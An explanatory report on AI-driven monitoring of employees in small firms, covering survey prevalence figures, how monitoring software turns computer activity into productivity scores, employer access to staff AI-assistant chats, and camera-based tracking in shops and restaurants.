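# AI monitoring of employees in small businesses: how it works, what it does to workers and what the law allows

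## What AI monitoring of staff is and how many small firms use it

AI monitoring of employees is the use of artificial intelligence to collect or interpret records of what workers do, say or type, or where they are. The records come from office computers, shop cameras, headsets, phones and vans. Employers have long kept such records, first with punch clocks and later with closed-circuit television (CCTV) and keystroke loggers. Newer software analyses these records automatically and gives the employer a summary, an alert or a score. Critics and journalists often call such products "bossware". Ride-hailing and delivery platforms were the best-known early users of automated management. Most of the research concerns them and other large employers, but a café with six staff can now subscribe to similar tools.

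Here, a small firm has fewer than 50 employees and a micro firm fewer than 10, the usual cutoffs in European statistics. Among the smallest employers, 2024 survey figures for monitoring range from 13% of workplaces to 31% of employees, depending on who answered and what the question covered. Both figures include a lot of software that doesn't use AI.

### Monitoring, algorithmic management and behavioural scoring

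Monitoring means collecting records of workers by any technical means. A plumbing firm that fits GPS trackers to its four vans is monitoring its plumbers, even if nobody looks at the location data.

Algorithmic management is software that does part of a manager's job: instructing workers, monitoring them or evaluating them. The OECD policy brief *How widespread is algorithmic management in workplaces?* lists 15 uses. Instruction covers rotas, the allocation of tasks and clients, and directions for doing a task. Monitoring covers working time, finished tasks, speed, location, the content or tone of calls and emails, fatigue, and health and safety. Evaluation covers setting targets, rewarding good work, sanctioning poor work and keeping a leaderboard. A restaurant can do all three with one rota program that assigns shifts, logs when each waiter clocks in and ranks the waiters by sales per hour.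 Such a program can run on a few fixed rules, so the European Commission's Joint Research Centre defines algorithmic management as computer-programmed coordination of labour, with or without AI.

Behavioural scoring is the rating of a worker's conduct, such as friendliness, driving style or attentiveness, from monitored data. A dental practice does this when its phone software scores each receptionist's calls for warmth. The practice's phone log already records how many rings she took to answer, but a warmth score requires somebody to decide what warmth sounds like and build that into the software.

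How much the software decides also varies. *Digitalisation, artificial intelligence and algorithmic management in the workplace* (De Micheli, Dente and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Parliament, distinguishes three levels. At the lowest, a dashboard displays figures and a manager interprets them. At the second, the software proposes something, such as next week's shifts, and a manager approves it. At the highest, the software acts with little or no human involvement. According to the study, most applications now in use assist or advise a manager, and few automate the decision outright. The study also includes ordinary tools that were not designed for management, such as WhatsApp groups, which are familiar to small firms and can put workers under strong control and pressure.

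### What AI adds to the time clock and the camera

A time clock records a name and an hour, and an owner can read a week of entries in a minute. Cameras and phone recorders produce images and sound, which take about as long to review as they took to record. A shop with four cameras and a ten-hour day records 40 hours of footage daily, and in practice the owner looks at it only when the till is short. Keystroke loggers produce a count that is easy to read, but 4,000 keystrokes look the same whether the worker was typing invoices or chatting to a friend.

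AI models can read this unstructured material. A vision-language model, which takes images and a written question and answers in text, can check camera frames for customers waiting at an empty counter. It can also sort screenshots into work and non-work. Speech recognition transcribes every call, and a language model can then summarise and grade all the transcripts, whereas a supervisor might have listened to two calls a month. The models' answers may be wrong, but the owner's lack of time no longer protects workers from most scrutiny, and the models keep getting cheaper.

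### How a small firm differs

In a firm of several hundred people, several staff usually handle a monitoring record before the firm acts on it. Somebody in IT runs the software, a line manager reads the output, the personnel department handles the warning, and a lawyer or union representative may review the dismissal. A firm of eight seldom has a personnel department, a lawyer or a union. The owner often buys the software, watches the feed, judges the worker and carries out the dismissal personally, and may do all of this in one afternoon.

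In European data, De Micheli and colleagues found that 47% of workers with a union or health and safety representative at their workplace were exposed to algorithmic management, compared with 32% of those without one. They attribute the difference to represented workplaces being larger and more formal. So workers in small firms are less likely to be exposed to such software, but those who are exposed are also less likely to have a representative who can question it. EU law also exempts small undertakings from the general duty to inform and consult staff.

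Staff also have less privacy in a small team. A department average over 200 people reveals almost nothing about any one of them. But if a shop's four staff have an average productivity score of 70 for the week, and the average without Ana is 76, the owner can work out that Ana scored 52 (4 × 70 − 3 × 76), even if the software displays only team averages. Usually the owner doesn't need to do any arithmetic, because they know who was on shift at the time. There may also be nobody else doing Ana's job, which leaves no comparable score to judge hers against.

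An owner's closeness to staff can also help the worker. An owner who was in the shop knows that the delivery came late and that Ana spent an hour calming a customer, and can disregard a bad score for those reasons. A regional manager reading a dashboard would not know about either. Owners may or may not disregard such scores in practice.

### Why owners monitor, and why others do not

Owners who monitor staff tend to say they do it because of missing stock or cash, staff who work out of sight, arguments over hours, or safety. The statistics fit these motives reasonably well. In a survey for the European Commission, Gonzalez Vazquez, Fernandez Macias and colleagues found that recording working time is the most common form of digital monitoring in the European Union (*Digital Monitoring, Algorithmic Management and the Platformisation of Work in Europe*, 2025). They also found very heavy camera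 use in gambling and betting, which they link to the risk of theft and fraud. The share of workplaces with employees regularly working from home rose from 13% in 2019 to 23% in 2024, according to *First findings of the Fourth European Survey of Enterprises*, a report by the EU's workplace safety agency, EU-OSHA.

Some employers have less choice. Eurofound's *Algorithmic management in European workplaces* (2026) points out that regulation may drive the use of such software in transport and financial services. Other employers like the results. In the OECD survey, 60% of the managers who used these tools thought their own decisions had improved, mainly because they had more information and could decide faster. This finding relies on managers' opinions of their own decisions, and the survey left out firms with fewer than 20 employees.

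Owners can also end up using monitoring tools for more than their original purpose. A camera put up to guard against shoplifters also records how long the cashier spends on her phone, and once software can search the footage for phones, the owner can check this with no extra effort.

Cost was the leading reason for not adopting algorithmic management in all six countries of the OECD survey, and De Micheli and colleagues report that 79% of firms without such tools cited it. Staff resistance came second in France, Germany, Italy, Spain and Japan, where between 56% and 67% of non-adopters mentioned it, and concern for workers came third. In the United States, a lack of skills came second. A micro firm would buy fewer licences than these firms, but it also has less revenue to pay for them and probably nobody to set the system up. Cheaper AI models address cost directly but do little about staff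 resistance, and the owner of an eight-person firm works with those staff every day.

### How common it is

Five large surveys from 2024 and early 2025 are relevant to this question, and their headline results range from 14.5% to 90%. The table shows what each one counted. ESENER is the safety agency's survey of employers, Eurobarometer is the European Commission's opinion poll, and AIM-WORK is the Commission survey that Gonzalez Vazquez and colleagues analysed.

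| Survey | Who answered | Employers left out | What counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Working Conditions Survey 2024 | More than 27,000 workers in the EU, face to face | None | A computer program monitors performance, allocates tasks or sets hours | 42.3% of workers |
| Eurobarometer 554 | About 26,000 people in the EU | None | Digital tools at the workplace for any of six functions, from hiring to safety | 51.3% of workers |
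| ESENER 2024 | 41,458 workplaces in 30 countries | Under 5 people | Machines, systems or computers that allocate work or monitor staff | 14.5% of EU workplaces |
| OECD employer survey 2024 | 6,047 mid-level managers in six countries | Under 20 employees | Any of 15 uses of software | 90% of firms in the US, 79% in four EU countries, 40% in Japan |
| AIM-WORK 2024–25 | 70,316 people in the EU, by mobile phone | None | Each practice separately | 37% have their hours recorded digitally, 14% work under cameras |

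The best figures by firm size come from Eurofound's *European Working Conditions Survey 2024* (2025), which is based on interviews with a probability sample between February and December 2024. De Micheli and colleagues counted an employee as exposed if a computer program did at least one of the three things in the table. By that measure, exposure rises steadily with firm size across the EU, but less consistently within individual countries.

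| Share of employees exposed (%) | Under 10 employees | 10–49 | 50–249 | 250 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU | 31 | 41 | 47 | 53 |
| Denmark | 53 | 74 | 73 | 79 |
| France | 21 | 33 | 42 | 55 |
| Germany | 23 | 35 | 40 | 46 |
| Netherlands | 69 | 67 | 64 | 63 |
| Poland | 18 | 37 | 45 | 59 |

Country evidently matters at least as much as firm size. An employee of a Danish micro firm is as likely to be exposed to monitoring as the average employee of a large European firm. In the Netherlands, exposure is, if anything, higher in smaller firms.

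ESENER shows much lower use, but a similar rise with workplace size. Between May and October 2024, the person who knew most about health and safety answered for each workplace. De Micheli and colleagues report that 13% of micro and 28% of large establishments used algorithmic management. EU-OSHA surveyed only establishments with at least five people, so "micro" here means five to nine people and leaves out the very smallest employers. An establishment is a single workplace and may be only part of a firm, so a seven-person branch of a supermarket chain that uses head office's software can be in the same class as a family bakery. Desmarais (2025) reported for Euronews on a Commission study by the Lithuanian agency Visionary Analytics, which put the share at a quarter of European workplaces, between the estimates from ESENER and the surveys of workers.

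### Why the figures differ so much

Part of the gap arises because some figures count people and others count firms. If nine firms have five employees each and no monitoring software, and a tenth firm has 255 employees and a full monitoring system, then 10% of firms use monitoring but 85% of workers are in a firm that uses it. Most workplaces are small, and large ones use more software, so the share of workplaces that use monitoring will be well below the share of workers employed in them.

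That cannot fully explain the gap, though, because the gap remains among micro firms, which are all about the same size. There, the figures are 31% of employees and 13% of establishments. The missing workplaces with under five people may account for some of the difference, but the wording of the questions probably accounts for more. A waitress who gets her shifts from an app may well answer that a computer program determines her hours, while her employer, interviewed about accident prevention, may not think of the app as a system that allocates work.

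The OECD's figures are very high for a different reason. *Algorithmic management in the workplace* (Milanez, Lemmens and Ruggiu, 2025) describes a survey that counted a firm as an adopter if it had any one of the 15 uses, including software that collects data on workers without processing them. A long list raises the total even when each practice is uncommon. If 15% of firms had each tool and firms picked their tools independently, 1 − 0.85¹⁵, or about 91%, would have at least one. Real firms buy tools in bundles, which lowers the total, but it can still be near 80%. In Germany the OECD figure is 78% of firms and the ESENER figure is 16.5% of workplaces; in Italy they are 76% and 7.7%.

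Gonzalez Vazquez and colleagues object that so broad a definition groups a company that records working hours digitally with one that combines intrusive surveillance and automated evaluation. They count monitoring and algorithmic management separately, as do Mariscal de Gante Martin and Villani (2026), who argue that monitoring is more common in the EU and deserves separate study. This seems the right approach for small firms, because an owner with a camera over the till and a paper rota monitors staff but does no real algorithmic management.

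Differences in wording also change the ranking of countries. Denmark has the highest exposure in the working conditions survey, at 70.1%, but is below the EU average in Eurobarometer, at 47%. Both surveys interviewed workers in the same year, so firm size cannot explain the difference. Eurobarometer counted tools used anywhere at the workplace, including hiring software, whether or not they affected the respondent. De Micheli and colleagues reasonably conclude that the surveys do not allow a clear benchmark for the EU.

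Even the 42% figure is uncertain. In its own analysis of the same survey, Eurofound reports that a computer program monitors the performance of 19% of EU employees, allocates tasks for 18% and determines working hours for 10%. These shares add up to 47%, so the total for "any of the three" could be 42% only if hardly anyone were subject to more than one. That is implausible, because one product often combines these functions. The two teams probably used different cutoffs. Respondents could answer by degree, and Eurofound's *Prevalence of algorithmic management in the EU by sector (%)* (2026) counts programs that perform a function to a large extent or to some extent.

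This problem may affect the differences between firm sizes less than the percentages themselves. If performance monitoring falls in micro firms by the same proportion as De Micheli's combined measure, about 14% of micro-firm employees work under a program that monitors their performance (19 × 31/42). This is a rough calculation, not a survey result, but it is a better estimate of monitoring in the smallest firms than the 31%, which also counts people whose only contact with the software is a rota.

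There is little data by firm size outside the EU. None of the five surveys covers Britain or Canada, and the American figure of 90% comes from firms with at least 20 employees. More than three-quarters of the American managers said their firms had ten or more of the 15 tools, according to the OECD, whereas European firms tended to have far fewer. American use may not be lower in smaller firms, even though the European worker data show that pattern. Within the OECD survey, De Micheli and colleagues found a clear size difference only in France, and little difference between small and large firms in Germany, Italy and Spain.

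### Which tools employers use

Figures for single tools say more about a worker's day than any of the totals. De Micheli and colleagues give these shares of European firms, under the same headings as the OECD's list:

| What the software tracks | Share of firms (%) |
|---|---|
| Working time | 44 |
| Completion of tasks | 40 |
| Speed of work | 15 |
| Health and safety | 15 |
| Location | 12 |
| Content or tone of conversations and emails | 6 |
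| Fatigue or alertness | 5 |

The tools that most need AI are the least common. A clock can record hours, but judging the tone of a conversation takes a model of some kind, and in mid-2024 about one firm in seventeen had a tool that did this. Employers also seemed more willing to use software to reward workers than to punish them. Across all six countries in the OECD survey, 23% of firms had tools for rewarding good performance and 14% had tools for sanctioning poor performance.

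The order is similar in workers' answers. Gonzalez Vazquez and colleagues found in AIM-WORK that 37% of EU workers had their hours monitored digitally and 36% had their comings and goings monitored, for instance by swipe card. The share was 14% for cameras, 14% for internet use, 12% for calls or emails, and 11% for computer use (keystrokes, screens or documents). The true shares may be higher, because workers can only report monitoring they know about, and only about half said their employer had explicitly told them about its monitoring.

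Camera monitoring varies the most between countries. About half of workers in Romania, Malta and Bulgaria reported it, compared with 5% in Germany, Austria and Sweden. The authors suggest that legal restrictions may help explain the low levels in countries such as Germany. Small shops in Bucharest or Sofia therefore often already have cameras whose footage AI could analyse.

Firm size itself may have little to do with how much a worker is managed by software. Gonzalez Vazquez and colleagues compared 37,269 workers in firms of different sizes, using a regression that held constant their country, industry, occupation, education, age, sex and digital tools. The coefficients for firm size ranged from −0.13 to 0.09, and none was statistically significant. By comparison, the coefficient was 0.48 for working in Spain rather than Germany, and 1.07 for using only a phone or tablet rather than no digital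 tools. The outcome was algorithmic management, excluding monitoring, and the model explained only 13% of the variation.

Small firms may use less of this software because of the trades they are in. Shops, restaurants and builders make up much of the small-business economy, and in De Micheli and colleagues' data 39% of workers in commerce and hospitality and 30% in construction were exposed, compared with 69% in financial services. But the regression may also understate the effect of size. If small firms have less software partly because they have fewer digital devices, holding devices constant excludes that part of the difference.

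The result for phones is the most relevant to small employers. Workers whose only digital tool was a mobile device reported an average of 1.62 forms of algorithmic management, against 0.95 for all workers. A cleaning company or a plumber with three employees may have no office network or time clock, but its staff carry phones, which can deliver instructions, record their location and relay customers' ratings.

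## How computer activity becomes a productivity score

An office computer records more of a working day than a phone does. Suppose Joanne looks after tenants, invoices and adverts at a lettings agency with nine staff, and the owner has put monitoring software on her computer. She works 480 minutes, not counting lunch, and in the evening the owner's dashboard shows her productivity as 62.5%. The software calculates this score from which program she had open, whether she touched the keyboard or mouse, and a list that marks each program as productive or not. It has no information about whether the invoices were right or whether she filled an empty flat.

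### What the software records

The software's basic record is the active window, which is the program at the front of the screen, along with its title and any web address. The title is revealing because it usually includes the name of the file or web page. The software also registers keyboard and mouse input. Hubstaff's *Activity & tracking* explains that its software marks every second as active or inactive but doesn't store which keys the worker pressed or where she clicked.

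Other products collect more. WebWork's *Employee Daily Activity Monitoring* advertises a log that shows, for every tracked minute, the task, the programs and sites in use, the activity level, screenshots and the IP address. Deskcove's *How to configure screenshot, idle, webcam and activity settings for each person* describes settings that let an owner take a screenshot of all of an employee's monitors every ten minutes, blurred or not, and switch on the webcam. At that rate, Joanne's day produces 48 screenshots, and the whole agency's produces 432. If the owner turns activity tracking off, Deskcove still displays a focus score of 100% for everyone. All nine platforms examined in *Workplace monitoring platforms are sharing your data* (2026) shared identifying worker data with third parties.

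When input stops, the software uses a time limit to estimate whether the worker has stopped working. Flowace marks her as idle after three minutes by default, while Hubstaff waits 20. ActivTrak has an intermediate category called passive time. According to ActivTrak's *Active Time and Passive Time*, the first two minutes without input count as active and the next five as passive, both under the label of the last program the worker used. After that, the time is inactive. But in the example in ActivTrak's *Glossary*, passive time ends five minutes after the last input, not seven.

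### How each minute gets its label

Joanne spends 300 minutes in Excel, email and the accounts program, which the software labels productive. She spends 60 minutes on a new site for checking tenants' references, which the software labels neutral because nobody has rated it. She spends another 40 minutes on Facebook, which it labels unproductive. She spends the remaining 80 minutes on eight ten-minute phone calls with tenants, and the software records that time as idle.

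Some monitoring software comes with productivity labels already set. Time Doctor's *Productivity Ratings* lists Excel as productive and Facebook as unproductive by default, and leaves many other sites unrated. The employer can change a rating for the company, a group or one person, and the most specific setting applies. InterGuard rates everything as neutral by default. ActivTrak's *Activity Classification* reports that its automatic labels cover over 90% of activity time and are based on anonymised data from other customers. Unless the employer changes them, the labels ActivTrak gives an employee's programs therefore depend largely on data from other firms.

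But Joanne was on Facebook to advertise flats. A default list suits her job badly, and many jobs in small firms are like hers, with one person doing the work of several departments. ActivTrak lets only customers on paid plans set different labels for different groups of staff, so a firm on the free plan has one list for everybody. In a product like DeskTime, Joanne couldn't correct the list herself, because only the company owner and administrators can change the labels, according to DeskTime's *What is the difference between app productivity levels*.

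Products also differ in whether a changed setting applies to past activity. In ActivTrak, a new label for a site applies to all earlier use. An owner who learns about the adverts can therefore correct last month's scores, but an owner who has quarrelled with an employee can also lower them. StaffCounter's *How to set productivity values for different activities?* describes the opposite rule, under which earlier activity stays neutral permanently. Changes to ActivTrak's idle settings don't apply to past activity either, so if the owner finds that the time limit was too short for phone work, changing it doesn't restore the lost minutes.

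### The formula, and how much the labels matter

Flowace's *Terminology Guide (Productivity UseCase)* gives the usual formula:

productivity score = productive minutes ÷ logged minutes × 100

For Joanne, that is 300 ÷ 480, or 62.5%. If the owner counts the phone calls as productive, her score rises to 380 ÷ 480, or 79.2%. If the owner also counts Facebook and the reference-checking site as productive, which they were for her, it rises to 480 ÷ 480, or 100%. Joanne did the same work in all three cases. The 37.5-point difference comes entirely from the owner's choices on a settings page, probably made once and in a hurry.

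Vendors know that phone calls are a problem and have tried to fix it in different ways. When a worker returns to the computer, Flowace shows a pop-up where she picks an activity, such as "Client Meeting", that the administrator has already rated. ActivTrak can count offline meetings and calls if they are in the worker's calendar, which works for a scheduled viewing but not for an unexpected call from a tenant with a burst pipe. We360.ai has a special label for meeting software and says in its guide, *Productivity mapping*, that people in "crucial but passive meetings will no longer be penalized", which implies that the ordinary labels did penalise them.

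The arithmetic also differs between products. The table applies several published rules to Joanne's day, assuming that she had a productive program open when each call began and that none of the calls was in her calendar.

| Rule | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Flowace, written formula | 300 ÷ 480 | 62.5% |
| Flowace, as applied in its own example | 300 ÷ 400 | 75.0% |
| ActivTrak, summary view | 356 ÷ 456 | 78.1% |
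| ActivTrak, detailed view | 316 ÷ 456 | 69.3% |
| InterGuard, points | 600 + 60 − 80 − 80 | 500 points |

ActivTrak credits seven minutes of each ten-minute call to the program Joanne had open and drops the other three from the total. The summary view counts all seven as productive, but the detailed view counts only the two active minutes. Joanne's score therefore differs by almost nine points between the two views.

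The second Flowace row reflects a mistake in the company's guide. The guide's example is a fictional employee, Priya, who has 343 productive minutes in a logged day of 556. Her score under the guide's formula is 61.7%, but the guide reports 69.9% because the example leaves out her idle time and divides by 491. The logged day also includes Priya's 45-minute lunch, which the guide counts as unproductive, along with "bio breaks". If lunch were left out of the logged day, her score under the formula would rise to 67.1%.

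InterGuard's *Activity Productivity* describes a points system rather than a percentage: two points for each productive minute, one for a neutral minute, minus two for an unproductive minute and minus one for an inactive one. A worker therefore loses more points for reading a news site classed as unproductive than for leaving the computer idle. InterGuard then ranks each worker within the group, which doesn't require AI. The ranking is relative, so someone in a nine-person agency will come last even if all nine work hard.

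### Activity rates

Many products also report an activity rate, which is easy to mistake for a productivity score. Hubstaff divides the active seconds in a ten-minute block by 600. In its own example, a worker who types for 30 seconds and then watches a training video for nine and a half minutes gets 5%. Hubstaff's *Idle Time vs. Unproductive Time* describes a programmer who scores about 67% and an account executive on the phone who scores about 10%, and warns against comparing the two.

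Hubstaff sensibly advises employers to avoid quotas based on activity rates, compare workers with their own past figures and put output first. But it opens the help page containing the warning about quotas by promising that activity levels show "exactly how productive you or your team are", which will mislead an owner who reads only the first paragraph.

Even the same keystrokes and clicks can produce different scores, depending on the formula. WebWork offers several ways to calculate the activity rate. One divides the total number of actions in a period by the number of minutes. Another scores each minute separately, up to a maximum of 100%, and averages the scores. Suppose 50 actions in a minute count as 100%. A worker who makes 250 actions in each of two minutes and none in the next eight has a rate of 100% by the first method and 20% by the second.

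### From the score to a warning or a pay cut

A score affects a worker once somebody sets a threshold for it. If Joanne's employer speaks to anyone who scores below 70%, she will be spoken to at 62.5% but not at 79.2%. Some products supply the threshold or something close to it. InterGuard colours time green, yellow or red and can email the owner a regular report on selected staff. Flowace calculates "missing hours" by subtracting active screen time from the hours the employer expects. By that calculation, Priya is 58 minutes short of her seven hours, even though she spent 75 minutes on a client call and a training session that the same software labelled productive.

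Idle time can also reduce pay directly. After an idle period, Hubstaff either prompts the worker to choose whether to keep the time or discards it automatically, depending on the employer's setting. If the firm pays by the timesheet, the automatic setting cuts the worker's pay without anyone checking what she was doing. If Joanne earned £15 an hour and the software discarded all 80 minutes of her calls, she would lose £20 that day. Her calls last ten minutes each, so Hubstaff would keep that time under its 20-minute default, but might discard it under the shorter settings of five or ten minutes.

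A small French property company used a comparable system between September 2021 and October 2022 on the computers of some staff who worked from home. Botchorichvili's *France* identifies the software as Time Doctor. It recorded employees as inactive after a set period of 3 to 15 minutes without keyboard or mouse use, according to Lewis Silkin's *Property watch real estate company fined for excessive surveillance* (2025). Hogan Lovells, another law firm, adds that the company decided which websites were productive and that the software took regular screenshots. The company could deduct pay for idle time unless the employee justified it or made it up, as Arthur Cox's *Employee monitoring at work* explains, so staff had to prove that they had been working when they weren't typing. The French data protection authority fined the company €40,000 in December 2024, partly over its cameras. These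 accounts don't mention AI, and none of the functions they describe needs it.

### Visible and hidden versions

To challenge her score, a worker must first know about the software. Time Doctor and Teramind both sell versions that the worker can see and versions that run in the background. The table draws on Time Doctor's *Automatic App vs. Interactive Desktop App* and Teramind's *What are the differences between the Revealed, Stealth and Standard Agents?*.

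| Version | What the worker sees | Can she stop it? | Vendor's restriction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time Doctor Interactive | A timer on the screen | Yes, depending on settings | None |
| Time Doctor Automatic | Nothing | No | Not available in the EU |
| Teramind Revealed | A window with start and stop buttons | Yes | None |
| Teramind Standard | A notice at installation, then nothing | No | Only installs locally |
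| Teramind Stealth | Nothing | No | Vetted customers only |

The version of the software can also change the figures. Teramind's Standard and Stealth versions count time while the screen is locked, but the Revealed version doesn't. Time Doctor advises against using its Automatic version on computers that people also use privately, and lets employers restrict it to certain hours. ActivTrak runs in the background, whereas Hubstaff measures activity only while the worker's timer is on.

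Monitask goes further in concealing its program. Its *Frequently Asked Questions for Stealth Mode* tells owners to look for it under the name "Deskcap" and restricts it to company-owned computers. It is hard to know how many employers keep quiet about monitoring. Elizabeth Harz, chief executive of the company behind InterGuard, told AARP that the split was "about 50-50". Her estimate comes from experience with customers, but it is close to what European workers reported.

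### What language models add

Most of this scoring is old-fashioned counting. Language models now help fill in the labels and read the reports, the two tasks that used to take up the owner's time.

WorkTime's *AI employee productivity monitoring* describes a feature in which the employer types in a team's duties, the software suggests a rating for each program and website, and a person reviews the suggestions. If the owner of the lettings agency wrote that Joanne advertises flats on social media, the model might well rate Facebook as productive. The feature doesn't change existing ratings, so it wouldn't correct a mistake the owner had already made. It also wouldn't help with the 80 minutes of phone calls, because they took place outside any program. WorkTime takes no screenshots and doesn't record keystrokes or messages, so a product can use AI and still collect less data than older software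 does.

DeskTime's *Clear workday insights with AI Summary* describes a feature that writes a short summary of each worker's day, covering the main programs used, the balance between focused work and communication, and tips for improvement. Half an hour of tracked time is enough to produce one. Workers see their own summaries, and managers see those of their staff. Insightful has announced a chatbot that uses monitoring data to answer managers' questions about their workforce. In January 2026, WebWork released a feature that continuously analyses all tracked activity and sends managers its findings without being asked, according to AZ Big Media's *WebWork launches AI-powered smart monitoring for employee productivity measurement*, which reads much like an advertisement.

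These summaries use the same minutes and labels as the percentage. If the software records Joanne as idle for 80 minutes, a model may write that she "had several long periods of inactivity in the afternoon". In a chart, the owner could click on a grey bar to see when the idle time was recorded, but the written summary sounds like a colleague's observation. A model with access to her calendar or call log might describe her afternoon more accurately.

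The software can also use data from email and chat. Simple tools only count and time messages. One that the U.S. Chamber of Commerce recommends to businesses shows who sends and receives the most emails and how fast each employee replies. A language model can also grade the content of messages for tone or helpfulness. Few European firms had this kind of software in 2024.

### What employers can see in AI assistants

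Staff increasingly write to AI assistants as well as to each other. A worker's prompts can reveal more than her emails, because she may ask the assistant about difficulties she would not want her boss to know about. How much of this the employer can read varies by provider.

ChatGPT Business, which takes between 2 and 200 paid seats, gives the owner the least information. According to OpenAI's *Managing data, sharing, and privacy in ChatGPT Business*, each member has a separate chat history, administrators see usage and credits but not private chats, and nobody can export the workspace's data. The usage figures are a poor guide to who uses the assistant. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Business* explains that members use up an included allowance before they draw on credits, so someone who chats all day may have used no credits.

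On Anthropic's Team and Enterprise plans, one person, the "Primary Owner", can export the organisation's conversations. In a nine-person firm, that is likely to be the boss. Anthropic's *Who owns and manages the data of my team?* says an export may include members' conversations with Claude, uploaded files and usage patterns. *Export your organization's data* adds that exports leave out anything a user has already deleted, so a worker can keep a chat out of an export by deleting it beforehand.

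Administrators may still be able to see conversations that a worker has deleted from Google's Gemini app. Those with Google Vault, a tool for keeping and searching company records, could already search and export Gemini conversations. In June 2026, Google also let them set rules for how long to keep the conversations (Google, 2026). If such a rule or a legal hold applies, a deleted chat disappears from the worker's screen but stays visible to the administrators. Vault is available in the Business Plus edition and above. The retention rules don't cover the Gemini features inside Gmail and Docs.

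Microsoft logs the prompts and responses in Copilot Chat and tells users that their IT administrator can view them. In Microsoft 365 Copilot, the version that works with a company's own files, workers can delete their history, but an employer's retention policy can keep a copy. Microsoft says the E5 licence also allows keyword searches of prompts and automatic alerts for inappropriate or risky ones.

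Google and Microsoft present these controls as tools for legal disputes, record-keeping and data security, and none of the four providers offers them as a way to score staff. But Teramind, a monitoring company, records complete prompts and responses on the worker's computer, whether she uses ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini or Claude Code. An owner who can't open Joanne's chats in ChatGPT Business could still read them through Teramind. Its dashboards show how often each person prompts an AI, what share of the prompts contains sensitive content, and whether the person used a work or personal account.

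## Cameras, headsets and location tracking in shops, restaurants and vans

People who cook, serve or deliver spend little of the day at a computer, so window titles and keystrokes reveal almost nothing about their work. *Brix Lens* (Narvaez, Giron and colleagues, 2026), a business plan by five University of Pennsylvania students, reports that clock-in and clock-out times are the only figures most restaurant operators have on their staff, and that managers judge the rest, such as cooking speed and idle time, by intuition. The students hoped to sell these operators a remedy, but their finding fits the European surveys, in which employers recorded working time most often.

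Software can turn pictures, sound and location data from cameras, headsets and phones into a statement about a particular worker, such as "Ben left customers waiting for 15 minutes on Tuesday". This takes several steps, and a mistake at any of them ends up in Ben's record.

### From camera footage to a staff record

Suppose Ben and Carla work in a sandwich shop with one camera above the counter. The software first finds them using a detection model, which draws a box around each person in a frame. The model can also draw boxes around plates or burgers if somebody has trained it to find those.

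Next, the software has to work out which boxes in successive frames belong to the same person. Simple trackers measure how much two boxes overlap:

overlap score = area the boxes share ÷ total area they cover

If Ben's box is 100 pixels wide and 200 high, and he moves 20 pixels to the side, his old and new boxes share 16,000 pixels and together cover 24,000. Dividing the first number by the second gives a score of 0.67, and the tracker treats both boxes as Ben. When Ben and Carla squeeze past each other, their boxes overlap too, and the tracker can swap them, so that the software credits Carla's work to Ben.

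The system also has to identify the person on screen. One way is face recognition, which converts a face into a list of numbers and looks for the closest match among the staff. Eyetelli's *Track barista shifts without lifting a finger* advertises such a product to coffee shops for $49 a month. The owner uploads a few photos of each barista and mounts a camera near the entrance. The software runs on the shop's own server and logs when each barista arrives and leaves. Eyetelli says this prevents forgotten clock-ins and "buddy punching", where one worker clocks in for another.

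The software often doesn't need faces to tell people apart. A uniform distinguishes staff from customers, but doesn't distinguish between employees who dress alike. The person at the till is probably whoever logged in to it, and the rota identifies anyone who works alone. This weakens some privacy features in small shops. An Intel case study describes a restaurant product called Viana, which removes faces and number plates from video before sending it to the cloud. An analyst at a chain's head office might then be unable to tell who was at the fryer, but the owner of a sandwich shop could find out from the rota.

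To recognise and time an activity, the software needs a definition of when it starts and stops. The Brix Lens prototype follows burger patties and labels each one as waiting, cooking or removed. A patty's cooking time runs from when it starts cooking until it leaves the grill. A database collects these times, and a dashboard shows the owner the averages. The averages measure a cook's work only if the owner knows who was at the grill. The students have tested the system only on footage from a home kitchen, where patties are much easier to follow than in a restaurant at lunchtime.

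Other products time people directly. Safari AI's *Real-time staff visibility across every shift* describes a product that uses a business's existing cameras to measure active and idle time at each workstation, and suggests basing performance pay on the data. The clients it names are larger organisations, such as the Charlotte Hornets basketball team, but a small shop could measure the same thing. If its software recorded the counter as idle whenever nobody stood there, Ben would lose active time each time he fetched bread from the storeroom.

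The last step is to match the video to the till. over.vision, which analyses restaurant staff on video, includes a link to the till in its basic plan. The software matches the two by time. If the till records a refund at 15:42, the software can find the footage from that minute and check whether a customer was at the counter. If the till's clock is ten minutes ahead of the camera's, the owner will see the wrong moment and possibly the wrong worker.

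### What a vision-language model replaces

A bakery can't use a detector trained on burger patties, but with a vision-language model the baker can type a question, such as "Is a customer waiting, and is anyone serving?" The model replaces the specially trained detector and the rules for recognising an activity, which used to require a programmer. Most of the other steps still need ordinary software.

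| Step | Usual software | Can a vision-language model replace it? |
|---|---|---|
| Find people and objects | Detector trained on labelled pictures | Yes |
| Follow one person between frames | Tracker | Only partly |
| Attach a name | Face matching, till login or rota | Rarely, for instance by reading a name badge |
| Recognise the activity | Hand-written rules or a second trained model | Yes |
| Time the activity | Clock and frame counter | No |
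| Match it to the till | Database | No, but it can summarise the result |

Suppose a program sends the model one frame from the sandwich shop every ten seconds, or 3,600 frames in a ten-hour day. If the model labels 90 of them "customer waiting, nobody serving", the program multiplies 90 by ten seconds and reports 15 minutes of unattended customers. Ben is on the rota, so those minutes are attributed to him. The model contributed only the 90 labels, some of which may be wrong.

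Leaving ten seconds between frames saves money, but a customer who waits eight seconds may not appear in any frame. Ben can also cross the whole shop between two frames, and a simple tracker then can't follow him because his boxes no longer overlap. An owner who wants to know how long Ben himself stood idle needs more frames or a separate tracker.

### Tables and waiters

TrustList's *Shire Intelligence* (2026) describes a restaurant product launched on 30 October 2026. It uses a restaurant's existing CCTV to estimate how far each table is through its meal, alerts waiters when guests are ready to order or pay, and assigns new parties to tables according to each waiter's workload. The cheapest plan starts at $40 a month and includes "staff efficiency analytics", though Capterra's *Shire Software Review 2026* (2026) gave a starting price of $250 eleven days before the launch. The company reports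 that 13 restaurants use the product and that it has cut the time parties occupy a table by 12%. TrustList notes that nobody has independently checked either figure.

An early version of the company's website, then called The Shire, includes a sample card for table 4. It shows that the table is occupied, the server is Tyler P., and the timer stands at 12 minutes and 4 seconds. The site advertises "throughput, latency, and efficiency per server". Such software doesn't have to recognise Tyler's face, because the restaurant has already assigned Tyler the table. If the guests are ready to order at 7:02 and somebody comes at 7:06, the software can add a four-minute delay to Tyler's record, even if Tyler spent that time carrying plates for a colleague with a party of twelve.

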